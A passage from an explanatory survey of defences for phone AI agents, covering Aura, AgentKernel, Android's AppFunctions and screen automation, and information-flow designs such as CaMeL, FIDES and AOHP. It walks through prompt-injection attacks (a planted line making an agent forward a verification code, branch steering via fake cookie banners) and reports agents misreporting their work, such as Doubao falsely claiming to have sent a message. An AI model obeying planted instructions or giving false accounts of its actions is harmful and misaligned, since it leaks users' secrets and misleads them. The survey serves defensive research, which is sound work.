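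Zou and colleagues also describe three harmful tasks that Doubao carried out and Aura didn't. In the first, the user asked the agent to fill in the gaps in a memo that turned out to describe an illegal chemical synthesis. Aura retrieved the memo as text, and its input filter and validator detected the purpose and stopped the task. In the second, Doubao had forwarded the passcode from a memo against the memo's instruction, but Aura's validator detected the contradiction and blocked the message. In the third, the user asked for a comment on a post that contained hate speech, and Aura's social media App Agent refused.

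All three cases required understanding the content, which Zou and colleagues say the filter, the validator and the App Agent did. They don't credit any of these results to the memory tags, the signatures or the network list.

### How much of the gain comes from the architecture

The differences are large, but several things changed at once in the comparison. Doubao was a finished product running on a phone and had to take and upload screenshots of apps. Aura ran on a simulated device and called mock interfaces written for the experiment. Aura's agents also used a different model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which Zou and colleagues chose for its speed.

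This matters most for the completion times. Aura finished 6.4 to 7.5 times as fast, and avoiding screenshots probably accounts for much of that. But a mock shop replies without a real server behind it, and a fast model shortens every step, so the experiment can't separate these effects. It also matters for the routine tasks, because a mock interface always offers exactly the function that the task needs. A gap of six or seven tasks out of 35 is also near the limit of what chance could produce.

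For the harmful tasks, the model itself may explain part of the gain, since Gemini 3 Flash may refuse to help with an illegal synthesis even without the kernel. The evaluation reports no *ablation*, a test repeated with one part of the system removed to show how much that part contributes. Running Gemini 3 Flash on the same tasks with the same mock interfaces but without the Agent Kernel would have shown what the kernel adds, and replacing the structured interfaces with screen automation would have shown what they add.

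The breakdown by type of harm raises a further problem. Zou and colleagues give it only for Doubao.

| Type of task | Tasks | Failures, standard | Failures, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Ethical compliance | 15 | 9 | 10 |
| Private information | 13 | 7 | 5 |
| Bias and fairness | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Offensiveness | 4 | 1 | 1 |

(One task counts under both private information and bias, so the rows add up to one more than the totals.)

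Neither Doubao mode failed any of the ten injection tasks, so Aura could at best equal them there. Its whole advantage comes from the other 35 tasks, most of which test whether an agent will refuse to do something harmful, offensive or unfair. A phone agent should be good at this, but it is not the main purpose of a mediating kernel, and a model with stricter training could do the same on an ordinary phone. The tasks on private information are closer to that purpose, and the passcode case is encouraging, but it did not include a planted instruction to mislead the agent.

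The evaluation therefore provides little evidence about the grocery attack. Ten fixed injections are also a weak test, as Jin and colleagues' results showed. None of the listed task types covers counterfeit apps, forged observations or data sent to an unknown server, so the evaluation did not test Aura's most solid rules, which address these threats.

The 4.4% figure is also uncertain. Aura had 2 failures in 45 tasks, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 15%. Doubao's intervals both start above 25%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the systems. However, the intervals assume that the 45 tasks fairly represent the risks, and Zou and colleagues picked the tasks by hand.

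The simulation shows that an agent with structured interfaces and several layers of checks can complete most simple tasks and refuse most harmful ones. That makes Aura worth building on a real phone, but a simulation can't establish Zou and colleagues' conclusion that it is practically deployable. They list several unsolved problems for a real phone. Manufacturers would need common formats for identity cards and critical nodes, phones differ in their security hardware, and the checks add delay. The filter also has trouble with slang, because a list of forbidden words can't determine whether a request to buy "snow" is about cocaine.

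### AgentKernel and the link to system calls

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), written by six of Aura's nine authors, later extended the design from phone agents to agents in general, including those that write and deploy software. It controls three adapters through which an agent reaches its language model, tools and stored memory, and leaves files, devices and processes to the kernel of the ordinary operating system underneath.

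Zou and colleagues' main example resembles the grocery order. One agent reviews proposed changes to a program, and another releases the approved ones. An attacker hides an instruction in a comment on a change. The first agent includes the instruction in a summary, the summary goes into memory, and the second agent trusts it and releases malicious code. Zou and colleagues note that such an instruction is well-formed data when it arrives in a structured reply, so no ordinary system rule would block it.

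AgentKernel combines permissions by intersection. If S_dev is what the developer declared, S_ops what the operator granted and S_ctx what the current context allows, the agent's effective permissions are

S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx

Suppose the developer of a grocery agent allows orders and refunds, the phone's owner allows only orders, and the current task involves one shop. The agent can then place orders at that shop and do nothing else. A careless setting at one level can't grant a permission that another level denies. When an agent starts a helper agent, the helper's maximum permissions must also fall within its parent's.

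AgentKernel also makes memory labels finer. It works out which sources support each item in memory and gives the item two labels, one for whether its source is trustworthy and one for whether it is secret. Labeling the whole session at once would be nearly useless, because one web page and one private email would together make everything both untrusted and secret. In the grocery order, the code could be labeled secret and the attacker's number untrusted. A rule would need both labels to block the message without also blocking the charcoal.

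The largest addition concerns system calls. A check on a tool's inputs can't reveal what the tool does once it is running. A calendar tool might accept a harmless date and then start a second program that uploads the user's files. AgentKernel deals with this in four steps:

1. Before a tool runs, AgentKernel compares the request with the agent's ceiling, the tool's declared needs and the labels on the data.
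2. From these it computes a list of the files and network addresses that the tool may use for this one task.
3. It installs the list in the Linux kernel with eBPF, a mechanism for running small checking programs there, before the tool starts.
4. It watches the tool and every program that the tool starts, and pauses any that goes beyond the list.

This would strengthen Aura, which forbids App Agents from bypassing its checks with their own network code. With AgentKernel, the system would catch the connection itself. But a text to the attacker and a text to a friend involve much the same system calls. The operating system can enforce the list without verifying that it is right, so the outcome still depends on the comparison in the first step.

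AgentKernel also compares the agent's plan with a record of what its tools did. This would expose a false claim such as Doubao's that it had sent a message from the phone without a SIM card. The comparison happens after the tools have acted, and Zou and colleagues class it as detection rather than prevention.

The AgentKernel paper calls itself a positioning paper and reports no measurements of the system, whether of success rates, delays or attacks. It compares AgentKernel with six other systems on 15 capabilities, but the capabilities come from AgentKernel's own design and the ratings are the paper's own. The measurements it leaves for future work include the delay from installing a new list for every tool call and the time needed to label memories when there are millions of them.

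They acknowledge substantial limits. An attacker can write text that blurs the boundary between trusted and untrusted sources, so an item may get too favourable a label. Two of the checks use language models, and nobody has established how well those models resist attack when used this way. The trusted computing base is large and has not been minimised, although a reference monitor should be small enough to verify. No one has formally proved the guarantees. eBPF is part of Linux, so Android has a starting point, but iOS would need a different mechanism of equal strength.

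The guarantees also assume that the agent has no route around the three adapters. If it keeps an old password or direct access to files, mediation is incomplete, and Zou and colleagues leave whoever installs the system to prevent this. On a phone, screen automation would be another such route. If a manufacturer adopted this design but let agents keep their accessibility access, perhaps because many apps still had no App Agent, those agents could bypass the kernel by tapping through apps on the screen.

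## The case for extending Android and iOS

Aura needs a phone maker to ship it and app developers to write App Agents for it. Google and Apple can avoid much of that by adding agent controls to Android and iOS, which already run on billions of phones. The existing sandboxes, permissions and signatures stay in place, and apps that don't support agents keep working as before.

In February 2026, Google announced two ways for an agent to use an Android app. With AppFunctions, the app offers *declared functions*, which are actions described in a structured form that an agent can call without using the screen. With the other, named ComputerControl in Android's documentation, the agent reads and operates the app's ordinary screens in a session that the system manages. Google presents AppFunctions as the more structured and controlled route but accepts that many apps don't offer such functions yet.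 Screen automation lets agents use those apps without any work by the apps' developers.

AppFunctions would bring many of the benefits that Zou and colleagues expect from structured messages. How much security either approach adds depends on which checks Android performs.

### One AppFunctions call, step by step

Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* includes an example close to the grocery order. The user asks the agent to find a noodle recipe in Lisa's email and add the ingredients to a shopping list. The agent calls the email app's search function, picks out the ingredients and passes them to the shopping app as a list of names. That second call depends on the following steps:

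1. The shopping app's developer marks the function in the app's code and describes it in a comment. Google's software library turns this into a file that lists the functions the app offers.
2. Android adds the contents of the file to a search index on the phone when the app changes or the phone starts.
3. The agent searches the index for a suitable function.
4. The agent checks that the function is available, because an app can switch its functions on and off.
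5. The agent names the app and the function, fills in the parameters and hands the request to Android.
6. A system service checks the request and passes it to the shopping app.
7. The shopping app runs the function and returns a result or an error.

The agent needs the EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission to run another app's functions, although Google's *AppFunctionManager* also lists a separate system version of it. Early Android code, in a copy published by e Foundation (the developer of an Android-based system), gave the permission only to privileged system apps. Later readings of the source code by the blogger utzcoz and the online guide aospbooks describe a permission combined with a list of approved agents. The list also affects discovery. *Update AppSearch visibility for EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission* (MingWei, 2025) changed Android's code so that a caller must both hold the permission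 and be a valid agent to see the records that the permission protects.

The system service in step 6 does most of the checking. An early version, found in e Foundation's copy, verified the caller, its permission and the user profile it wanted to act in, and checked whether an organisation managed that profile. According to utzcoz, a later version first confirms that the caller is the app it claims to be and may act in that profile. It then applies any company policy, checks the permission and the agent's access to this app, and finally confirms that the function is on before starting the relevant part of the shopping app.

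Users can control an agent's access to each app, but the default is permissive. Android automatically gives the agent "always allow" access unless the app's developer has declared support for user control, and the user has to find the setting to restrict it. Google plans to ignore this declaration in a future release, presumably so that every app comes under user control.

Version 37.2 of Android's programming interface adds a more explicit form of consent. In Google's *AppInteractionManager*, an agent can open a session for a list of apps, and Android can ask the user to approve it. The same page describes settings screens for managing which agents may access which apps. Google's *AppInteractionSession* says consent can last for the whole session, so an agent doesn't need to ask again when it returns to an app during the same conversation. Android closes the session when it reaches a maximum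 lifetime.

Once the request has passed, the shopping app runs its own code in its own sandbox. The agent gets the result but never gets access to the app's files. The result can include temporary permission to open a particular item, such as a photo. That permission, like the access the share dialog gives, is close to a capability.

The app can also tell that an agent is calling, so a bank could offer agents a function for checking balances but none for payments. But the app can't tell which agent is calling. Google's *android.app.appfunctions* advises developers to treat all callers alike, and from Android 17 the system leaves the caller's name blank and withholds its signature. A bank that trusts the phone maker's agent but not another company's must therefore rely on Android's access settings.

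In the code that utzcoz read, Android records the agent, the app, the time and the duration after the call, and keeps the record for seven days. Google's *AppInteractionAttribution* adds a label that shows whether a user's query or a scheduled task triggered the action. The agent supplies this label with its request. If a stranger's message tricked the agent into making a call, the agent would probably still label it as the result of a user's query.

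This route also avoids the attacks that changed or faked the screen. Two weaknesses remain even before the agent reads a message. A counterfeit app can declare functions too, so the agent still has to choose the genuine app. A hostile developer could also put a prompt injection in the descriptions the planner's model reads, or in any guidance on how to combine functions. For now, Google limits the number of apps that can use the full system, which reduces both risks.

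### Screen automation in a separate session

ComputerControl builds on app streaming, an older Android feature. Since Android 13, phones have been able to run an app on a virtual display and stream it to another device, as the Android Open Source Project's *Companion app streaming* describes. The other device can send taps back, and in screen automation an agent takes its place.

The agent does not run this display by itself. e Foundation's *Move the core computer control logic to system server*, a copy of a change to Android, moved the main logic out of the agent's process and into a protected system process. The agent still owns the session but gets only a small set of operations. utzcoz describes how a session begins:

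- The agent names the session and the apps it wants to operate.
- If the user hasn't already given standing permission, Android shows a dialog with the choices to allow, always allow or refuse.
- Android checks that the phone is unlocked and that fewer than five sessions are running.
- Android creates the virtual display with its own touchscreen, keyboard and direction pad.

The agent can then open an app, take screenshots, tap, swipe and enter text. Its screenshots come from the session's display, not the one in the user's hand, so private notifications on the main display should stay out of its view.

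The user can watch through what Google calls live view, which mirrors the virtual display. *Allow VDM mirror display creation with ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL permission* (Pal, 2025) lets agents with this permission create a mirror. To take over, the user touches the mirrored image and Android forwards the touches to the app. The agent can also move the app to the main display. The session closes if the agent's process dies.

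Android limits which agents can operate apps and which apps they can operate. Under the rules in Google's *VirtualDeviceManager*, updated on September 16, 2026, an agent must hold a special permission, be on Google's list of approved agents and be the phone's current assistant. It may operate an app only if the app is on an approved list, the app is not on a blocked list, and the user has agreed to that agent operating that app. A manufacturer may shorten the approved list of apps but not extend it. These rules are tighter than utzcoz suggests in describing a tool for any app on the phone.

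utzcoz found two settings for a session. The strict one admits only the apps the agent named at the start, while the older one admits everything except the component that handles Android's permission prompts. Both prevent the agent from pressing "Allow" on such a prompt, which would give an app new powers.

The strict setting should stop the attack in which Qian and colleagues brought another app to the front just before the agent's tap, unless the agent had also named that app. It should also stop a fake login page that a different app opens full-screen. utzcoz doesn't mention floating windows, like the false "Refresh" notice that fooled Doubao. Text entry is also safer in the newer code, because the system passes the text straight to the field and the agent doesn't have to broadcast it to a keyboard.

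Android only partly solves the timing problem. It waits 2 to 3 seconds after the agent's last action, depending on the action, then signals that the screen has settled. The code marks this timer as temporary. A page that refreshes after the signal can still move the button before the agent's tap lands.

### What Google promises and what it warns about

Google's assistant Gemini uses both routes. Google commits to several safeguards for it in *Android's Agentic Future*. Gemini starts automating a task only when the user tells it to, and it can reach only the apps the user allows. Google designed it to ask for confirmation before a purchase, and a notification the user can't dismiss shows when it is operating an app.

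Google's help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* says Gemini "may pause" and ask the user to take control when a task requires a password, payment details, a new account or the final step of a transaction. Gemini also "aims to" ask before sending a message or changing a delivery address. The page warns that Gemini might complete a purchase without permission, order the wrong quantity or report an unfinished task as done, and says the user is responsible for such mistakes.

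The difference in wording matters because nobody outside Gemini can easily enforce these pauses. In the interface that utzcoz describes, Android receives only the position of a tap. Gemini has to recognise the purchase and stop, so the safeguard depends on the same model that an attacker is trying to mislead. An app can add its own protection by asking for a fingerprint or password before payment.

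Google is also open about prompt injection. Its help page warns that hidden instructions could, for example, make an agent place an order without confirmation, change the delivery address, or send messages through an app's chat function. Google calls monitoring the most important protection and advises users not to use screen automation for emergencies or sensitive information. The advice to monitor the agent fits poorly with a feature that Google designed to work in the background.

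Google's help page gives no rates for any of these errors, and its post on safeguards contains no results from attacks.

### What users can get now

The announcements mix finished features with plans. The table shows the position in early October 2026, as far as Google's documentation establishes it.

| Feature | State |
|---|---|
| AppFunctions in Android | Available on phones with Android 16 or later, though Google still calls it experimental |
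| Gemini's use of AppFunctions in some calendar, notes and tasks apps, and in Samsung Gallery | In use since at least February 2026; Gallery began on the Galaxy S26 |
| Gemini's use of other companies' functions | Private preview in May 2026; Google also offers a developer preview |
| Gemini's screen automation | Beta, with select apps on Pixel 10 phones and the Galaxy S26 series |
| Consent dialog and settings for each app in screen automation | Required by Google's rules for devices in September 2026; Gemini's own switches promised for later in 2026 |
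| Consent for a session of app interactions | Documented for version 37.2 |
| 24-hour history of assistants and the apps they used | Promised |
| New Android defences against prompt injection | In development |

9to5Google's *Google details MCP-like ‘AppFunctions’ that let Gemini use Android apps* reports that Google's own apps and phone makers' default apps already use AppFunctions. Other developers can apply for Google's Connected Apps Platform developer preview, which lets them test and publish functions for Gemini.

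The screen automation beta started with food delivery, grocery and rideshare apps in the United States and Korea. According to the help page, the beta excludes users under 18 and people signed in with a work or school account. The page describes a single permission for all screen automation, which users can set to always allow, ask every time or refuse. An earlier version of Google's rules for devices already required the user's consent for each app, and a later version added the requirement for a dialog and settings to manage that consent.

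The session interface is the least certain entry. Google's *API Diff Specification* (2026), generated on August 28, lists it as new in version 37.2 but doesn't show how many phones have it.

### Apple's version

Apple's counterpart to AppFunctions is App Intents, a framework it introduced with iOS 16 in 2022. A developer defines an action, its parameters and the code that performs it. Siri, the Shortcuts app and the phone's search can then run the action. The developer can require the user to unlock the phone first, or make the action pause until the user confirms it.

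That last option puts the check in a better place than Gemini's pause before a purchase, because the confirmation is built into the action and the app requests it regardless of how the assistant's model interprets the task. The check works only if the developer includes it, and the user still has to notice that something is wrong.

App Intents do not separate Siri's planning from what Siri reads. If a model-based assistant uses the text of a message returned by one action to choose its next action, the message can influence that choice, as it can with AppFunctions.

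On the Mac, Full Disk Access lets a program read most of the user's files, including other apps' data. Pandey (2026) reports in *Apple wants to stop you from blindly trusting AI agents* that Apple plans stricter controls on this permission because AI agents are gaining access to sensitive files, messages and browsing history. The iPhone has no equivalent permission for ordinary apps, so the plan is relevant to phones mainly as a warning about letting one permission cover everything an agent might read.

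### Which parts of the agent these controls isolate

Android's controls work mostly on execution. They do something for perception and almost nothing for planning.

| Control | Planning | Perception | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppFunctions | The model reads each result and chooses the next call | The agent receives only what the function returns | Android checks the agent, the app and the function |
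| Screen automation session | The model reads each screenshot and chooses the next tap | The agent sees one display, but everything on it | The agent can press any button in the permitted apps |
| Consent for each app | No effect | Keeps the agent from reading apps that the user refuses | Keeps the agent from acting in apps that the user refuses |
| Pause before a purchase in screen automation | The model decides when to pause | No effect | The user completes the step if the model pauses |
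| App Intents | The assistant's model chooses the action | The assistant receives what the action returns | The app can demand confirmation |

The system service for AppFunctions comes close to a reference monitor for the calls that pass through it. Like Aura's Agent Kernel, it sits between the agent and the app. An agent can't bypass it, because the app accepts these calls only from the system. The service checks identities and settings but has no taint labels, so it can't distinguish a phone number the user provided from one a stranger provided.

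Consent can also cover more than the task requires. The settings in version 37.2 cover an agent's access to an app, and the documentation describes no separate choice between reading from that app and sending through it. This hardly matters for a music app, but an agent given access to a texting app to read a shopping list could also send someone a verification code.

A developer could build a better separated agent on top of these controls. AppFunctions would make this easier, since a planner could set the sequence of calls before any of them returned text. Gemini may already do some of this. Google's help page mentions a restriction to apps and actions relevant to the task but doesn't explain how it works. However, Android accepts the same calls whether an agent keeps its planner separate or puts everything into a single context.

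### The grocery order by each route

Suppose first that the texting app and the grocery app both offer AppFunctions. The texting app has one function to search messages and another to send them. The user asks the agent to order the groceries listed in the group chat and approves a session for both apps. The agent's first call returns the message, which lists milk and charcoal and also contains the stranger's line about forwarding the code.

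If the model follows that line, it searches the messages again and finds the code from the email provider. Android doesn't ask the user to approve the search, because the session already covers the texting app. Android 17's delay on codes doesn't apply, since the search runs inside the default texting app, which is exempt. The agent then calls the function that sends messages, with the code as the text and the attacker's number as the recipient. The agent has the permission, the user has allowed the app and the function is enabled, so the system service forwards the request.

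The user could learn little from the log afterwards, because the record that utzcoz describes has no field for the function's name. It would show several uses of the texting app during a shopping task, at least one of which would have been to read the list.

The texting app's developer could prevent the leak by having the app keep verification codes out of search results, draft messages instead of sending them, or ask the user to confirm each new recipient. All of these are easier to build into a declared function than into a screen. But Android requires none of them, so preventing the leak depends on the developer's caution or the model's judgement.

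With screen automation, the attack fails at the start because the beta launched with food delivery, grocery and rideshare apps, so the agent couldn't open a texting app. It couldn't read the code or the shopping list, and the user would have to copy the list into the chat with Gemini. If the user also copied the stranger's line, the instruction would arrive as part of the user's own request, but Gemini still couldn't get the code without another way to read the messages. It has one for some apps, because it uses a connected app instead of screen automation when a connected app can do the task.

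The copied text could still add champagne to the order or change the delivery address. Gemini should stop before the final step and let the user place the order. The user would probably notice the champagne but could more easily miss a changed house number.

If Google later approved a texting app for screen automation, much of this protection would disappear. The agent could open the group chat, go back, open the message with the code and send it on, all within an app the user had permitted. Live view would show every step, but the user would have to be watching during those few seconds. Much of the current beta's safety therefore depends on the short list of apps, and Google wants to broaden these capabilities with Android 17.

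## The case for separating the planner from untrusted content and private data

Some researchers think that separating an agent's planner from the data the agent reads matters more than the choice of operating system. They want ordinary software to enforce this boundary inside the agent by keeping the planner from seeing text a stranger could have written and, in some designs, private data it doesn't need.

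The theory behind this separation is *information-flow control*. An app permission determines which apps may open a file, while information-flow control also restricts what can happen to the contents afterwards, even after a program has copied or summarized them.

### Labels for secrecy and trust

The first rules of this kind came from military computing. In the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula formalized how to handle documents at several levels of secrecy. In their model, a program may not read anything above its own level or write to anything below it. The second rule ("no write down") guards against programs that someone has tricked or tampered with, because even a hostile program that can read secrets can't copy them into a public file.

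Kenneth Biba reversed these rules to protect *integrity*, the trustworthiness of data. Under his rules, a program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to anything more trustworthy.

A phone agent needs to protect both secrecy and integrity. In the grocery example, secrecy means keeping the verification code from the attacker, and integrity means keeping the stranger's extra line out of the plan. Aura uses Bell and LaPadula's secrecy term, "No-Write-Down", for its tagged-memory rule, but that rule protects integrity, since Aura's tags don't record secrecy.

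In 1976, Dorothy Denning showed that one mathematical structure, a *lattice* of labels, can express both kinds of rule. Every piece of data has a label, and the labels are ordered from less to more restricted. Any two labels have a *join*, written ⊔, which is the least restricted label that is at least as restricted as both. If a program computes y from the inputs x₁ to xₙ, the label of y is

ℓ(y) = ℓ(x₁) ⊔ ℓ(x₂) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(xₙ)

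*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to agents, using labels with two parts. The integrity part is trusted or untrusted, and a result is untrusted if any of its inputs was. The secrecy part is the set of people who may read the data, and the join keeps only the people who appear in every input's set. If Alice and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob may read a summary of both.

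The agent's software then makes two checks before it calls a tool. It allows an action with real consequences only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it, and it sends data only to people permitted to read it. The first check blocks prompt injection, and the second limits what can leak if an injection succeeds anyway.

TaintDroid, a modified version of Android that William Enck and colleagues first presented in 2010, is a precedent for this on phones. It attached taint labels to private data, followed them through running apps and reported when labeled data left the phone. TaintDroid tracked only explicit flows, in which a program copies or transforms the data itself. An agent that texts a friend whenever the user's bank balance is low reveals something about the balance without copying it. Costa and colleagues accept the same gap. To close it, they would have to forbid almost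 any action that outsiders can observe once the agent has read something secret.

### Two models and a controller

Aura's memory tags had a problem because a language model's output doesn't show which inputs it used. Under the formula, the output's label has to be the join of the labels on everything in the model's context. Once the planner has read one message from a stranger, all its later decisions count as untrusted.

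Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, suggested using two models so that the planner never reads the message. The *privileged* model takes the user's request and can call tools. The *quarantined* model reads untrusted content and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes things between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the process is:

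1. The privileged model requests the email. The controller fetches it and stores it as a variable, $VAR1.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller puts the real text into a prompt for the quarantined model.
3. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2 and tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.

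The planner thus handles the names of variables but not their contents. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the planner.

Willison's post proposed the design without testing it, and he called the solution "pretty bad". The design makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. Untrusted text can also deceive the user directly, for example through a summary that tells them to paste scrambled text into a website.

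### CaMeL and the wrong address

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found another weakness in 2025, which Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose the user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The planner makes the right plan, but the quarantined model has to find the address. An attacker who can write in the notes can get that model to return the attacker's address instead, so the document goes to the attacker even though the steps of the plan haven't changed.

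Their system, CaMeL, has the privileged model, which sees only the user's request, write the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how a purpose-built interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. For Bob's document, the policy might require a trusted recipient. An address taken from the notes is untrusted because the notes are, so the interpreter would stop and ask the user.

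This arrangement could suit phones well. The planner never receives the user's messages, so it could be a large model in the cloud, while a smaller quarantined model reads the messages on the phone. Jin and colleagues found that a small on-device model was easier to fool than a large one, but in CaMeL a fooled quarantined model can only return a wrong value.

CaMeL's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted injections. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks and completed tasks about as well as an unprotected agent. The benchmark doesn't measure the work of writing and maintaining policies, which CaMeL's developers acknowledge burdens users. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticizes the choice of Python, whose errors and flexible types make it hard to guarantee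 in advance where information will flow. For instance, if a program fails only when a private number is large, anyone who sees it fail learns that the number is large.

### FIDES and the price of the checks

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built, plans one step at a time and hides data from the planner only when necessary. When a tool returns data that is more restricted than the planner's context, FIDES stores that data in a variable and shows the planner the rest. In a list of emails, the planner might see a trusted date next to a variable that stands for the untrusted text.

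The planner can pass a variable to another tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. The planner can also read the variable itself, but then its whole context takes on the variable's label, and the policy may block later actions. FIDES can limit the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, or a short list of options. A yes or no is too short to contain an instruction, so a policy may let the planner act on it even though it came from untrusted text.

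Costa and colleagues also used AgentDojo, combining each of its 97 user tasks with every attack goal from the same environment. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES without its policy checks. No attacks succeeded against either agent when both had the same kind of policy checks. Hiding data therefore mainly keeps the agent useful under those checks, as the task completion rates without attacks show.

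| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The basic agent's average score across the four environments fell from about 84% to 42% when it had to obey the checks. FIDES reached 50%, still far below the unprotected agent. Part of this loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes with variables, and a stronger reasoning model, o1, raised FIDES's score on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Both models are now old, so a current planner would probably lose less.

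The result of zero successful attacks needs two qualifications. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes against FIDES, which Costa and colleagues excluded after inspecting them by hand. One reason they gave for such exclusions was that an attack had changed only the wording of a text, not the agent's actions. More importantly, they marked as untrusted exactly the data fields that the benchmark's attacks use, whereas a phone maker wouldn't know in advance which fields attackers will choose. The experiment shows that the checks hold when the labels are right, but it didn't test how often the labels would be right on a phone.

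The checks can also prevent leaks when nobody is attacking. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example in which Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has emailed Alex a preview of the sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has also emailed Alex. A reply based on both emails has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco by itself.

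Microsoft (2026) added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, as an experimental feature in May 2026. FIDES is also an experimental feature in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, but neither product is a phone operating system.

### Agents that never read the data

Tiwari and Williams (2026) object in *Execute-Only Agents* that CaMeL and FIDES still let one of their models read hostile text, and they propose a design in which no model does. The planner writes a script from the user's request and a description of each tool, and it can test the script on invented data. The script then runs on the real data in an isolated environment, and the output goes to the user but never back to the model.

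This design works only for tasks that a script can do. Tiwari and Williams sorted AgentDojo's 97 tasks by hand. They judged that a script could do 20 without knowing anything about the data and another 56 by guessing its format. The other 21 required a model to read the content, for example to summarize it. The design could therefore handle 78% of the tasks in principle, but Tiwari and Williams have not yet measured how many it completes or how well it resists attacks.

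The 56 tasks in the middle are doubtful because people don't write messages in a fixed format. A script that expects one product per line would fail on "milk, and charcoal if they still have any". A script can copy a false address from the meeting notes as easily as a quarantined model can, so this design still needs to check values, as CaMeL does.

### Plans for a screen the planner can't see

All of these agents call tools with a clear meaning, such as "send an email". Separating the planner from untrusted content is harder in screen automation because the agent normally looks at the screen to decide what to do next. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its display.

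Their planner writes the entire plan before any model reads the screen, with a branch for each situation it can predict. While the plan runs, a quarantined vision model describes the screen and locates buttons. A second quarantined query checks the description against a prediction, such as that a cookie banner is visible, and returns yes or no. The interpreter then follows the matching branch. These plans averaged 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo.

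On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, this agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Smaller open models improved by up to 19%, so a careful plan helped them more than not seeing the screen hurt them. Foerster and colleagues counted a task as a success if at least one of several attempts succeeded, so a user who gets only one attempt may see worse results.

No text on the screen can add a step to such a plan, but an attacker can influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. In one of their attacks, an advert contained a fake cookie banner. The plan included a step for closing cookie banners, so the agent clicked on the advert and landed on the attacker's website. CaMeL's policies don't help here because a click at a certain position has no fixed meaning for a policy to refer to. Foerster and colleagues tried two defences,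 comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying structure and consulting a second model, and devised attacks that target the weakness of each.

Separating the planner should therefore achieve more on a phone whose apps offer declared functions than on one where the agent taps through screens.

Other work from 2026 extends CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, so that software can verify a plan before it runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* applies the separation to several agents that pass results to one another, as Aura's System Agent and App Agents do.

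### AOHP, a version for Android

*AOHP* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) modifies Android to add information-flow control, mainly for private data. When an agent reads an app's page, a file, a notification or a stored memory, Android first replaces sensitive values with typed placeholders. For example, a card number becomes a label containing "payment card" and a random identifier. The agent can see the type of data but not its value.

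The values themselves stay in a vault. If the agent needs to compare two addresses or format a phone number, it sends the placeholders to a trusted component, which performs the operation and returns another placeholder if the result is still sensitive. To pay, the agent calls this component to fill in the card field. The component checks the policy, gets the user's approval if necessary and enters the number directly.

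Each value also has a taint label. Before an app displays, stores or sends labeled data, AOHP checks its source, purpose and destination, and whether the user has agreed. The same record can later show the user how a value reached its destination.

Zhao and colleagues tested AOHP with the OpenClaw agent on 30 tasks in real apps and compared it with OpenClaw on ordinary Android.

| Measure | Ordinary Android | AOHP |
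|---|---|---|
| Average completion, with partial credit | 54.44% | 75.56% |
| Tasks fully completed | 13 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Tokens used | 7.10 million | 3.44 million (down 51.55%) |
| Time | 33.94 minutes | 18.93 minutes (down 44.21%) |

The figures for tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and time cover only the 11 tasks that the agent fully completed on both systems. These gains are weak evidence about the effect of placeholders, because AOHP also gives the agent a structured description of the screen, background displays, direct handling of files and a buffer that keeps short-lived notifications. Zhao and colleagues attribute the improvements to these interfaces. They didn't run AOHP with the data protection switched off, so how much the protection reduces task completion remains unknown.

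Their evidence on security is a case study of one payment app, which they wrote for the purpose and in which they marked the sensitive fields themselves. It consisted of five checks:

- Account details, card numbers, phone numbers and transactions appeared to the agent only as placeholders.
- Ordinary buttons and files worked without extra approval.
- Filling in transfer fields, confirming a payment and sharing a sensitive file required the user's consent.
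- AOHP refused requests outside the declared policy.
- It removed sensitive fields from notifications about transactions and kept their taint labels.

AOHP passed all five tests, but none of them involved a planted instruction. The tests also used only one cooperative app, so they don't establish how the system would perform with the thousands of apps that people use.

AOHP also protects the planner differently than CaMeL does. It hides secrets from the planner but still lets ordinary text from strangers through. Pirch and colleagues found that several agents, including OpenClaw, mix trusted and untrusted data in one context. A planted instruction can therefore still change OpenClaw's plan, and AOHP then has to catch the result when private data is about to be sent out.

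### The grocery order, variable by variable

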